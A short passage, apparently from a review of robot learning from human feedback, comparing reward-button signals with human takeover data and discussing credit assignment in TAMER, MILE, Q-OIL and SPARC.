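Some of these findings probably apply to reward buttons too. If people react to how the robot has done over the last stretch of the task, a learner should spread credit over that stretch. The short delay window in the original TAMER allows for a teacher's reaction time, but not for a teacher who waits to see whether the robot recovers. For the same reason, silence just before a punishment should not count as approval. MILE's formula could also describe a teacher with a button, though Korkmaz and Bıyık tested it only on takeovers. Pressing a button takes less effort than steering a robot arm, so silence from a teacher who is watching would be stronger evidence of approval.

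Q-OIL's use of two critics also supports Knox and Stone's conclusion that human advice works best when it influences the agent's choice of action without changing its lasting value estimates.

People take over because something is wrong, so takeover data cannot show how people praise or when they stop praising. Taking over also requires someone who can steer the robot at least roughly, while giving a reward does not. But a takeover, like SPARC's veto, can prevent a mistake.
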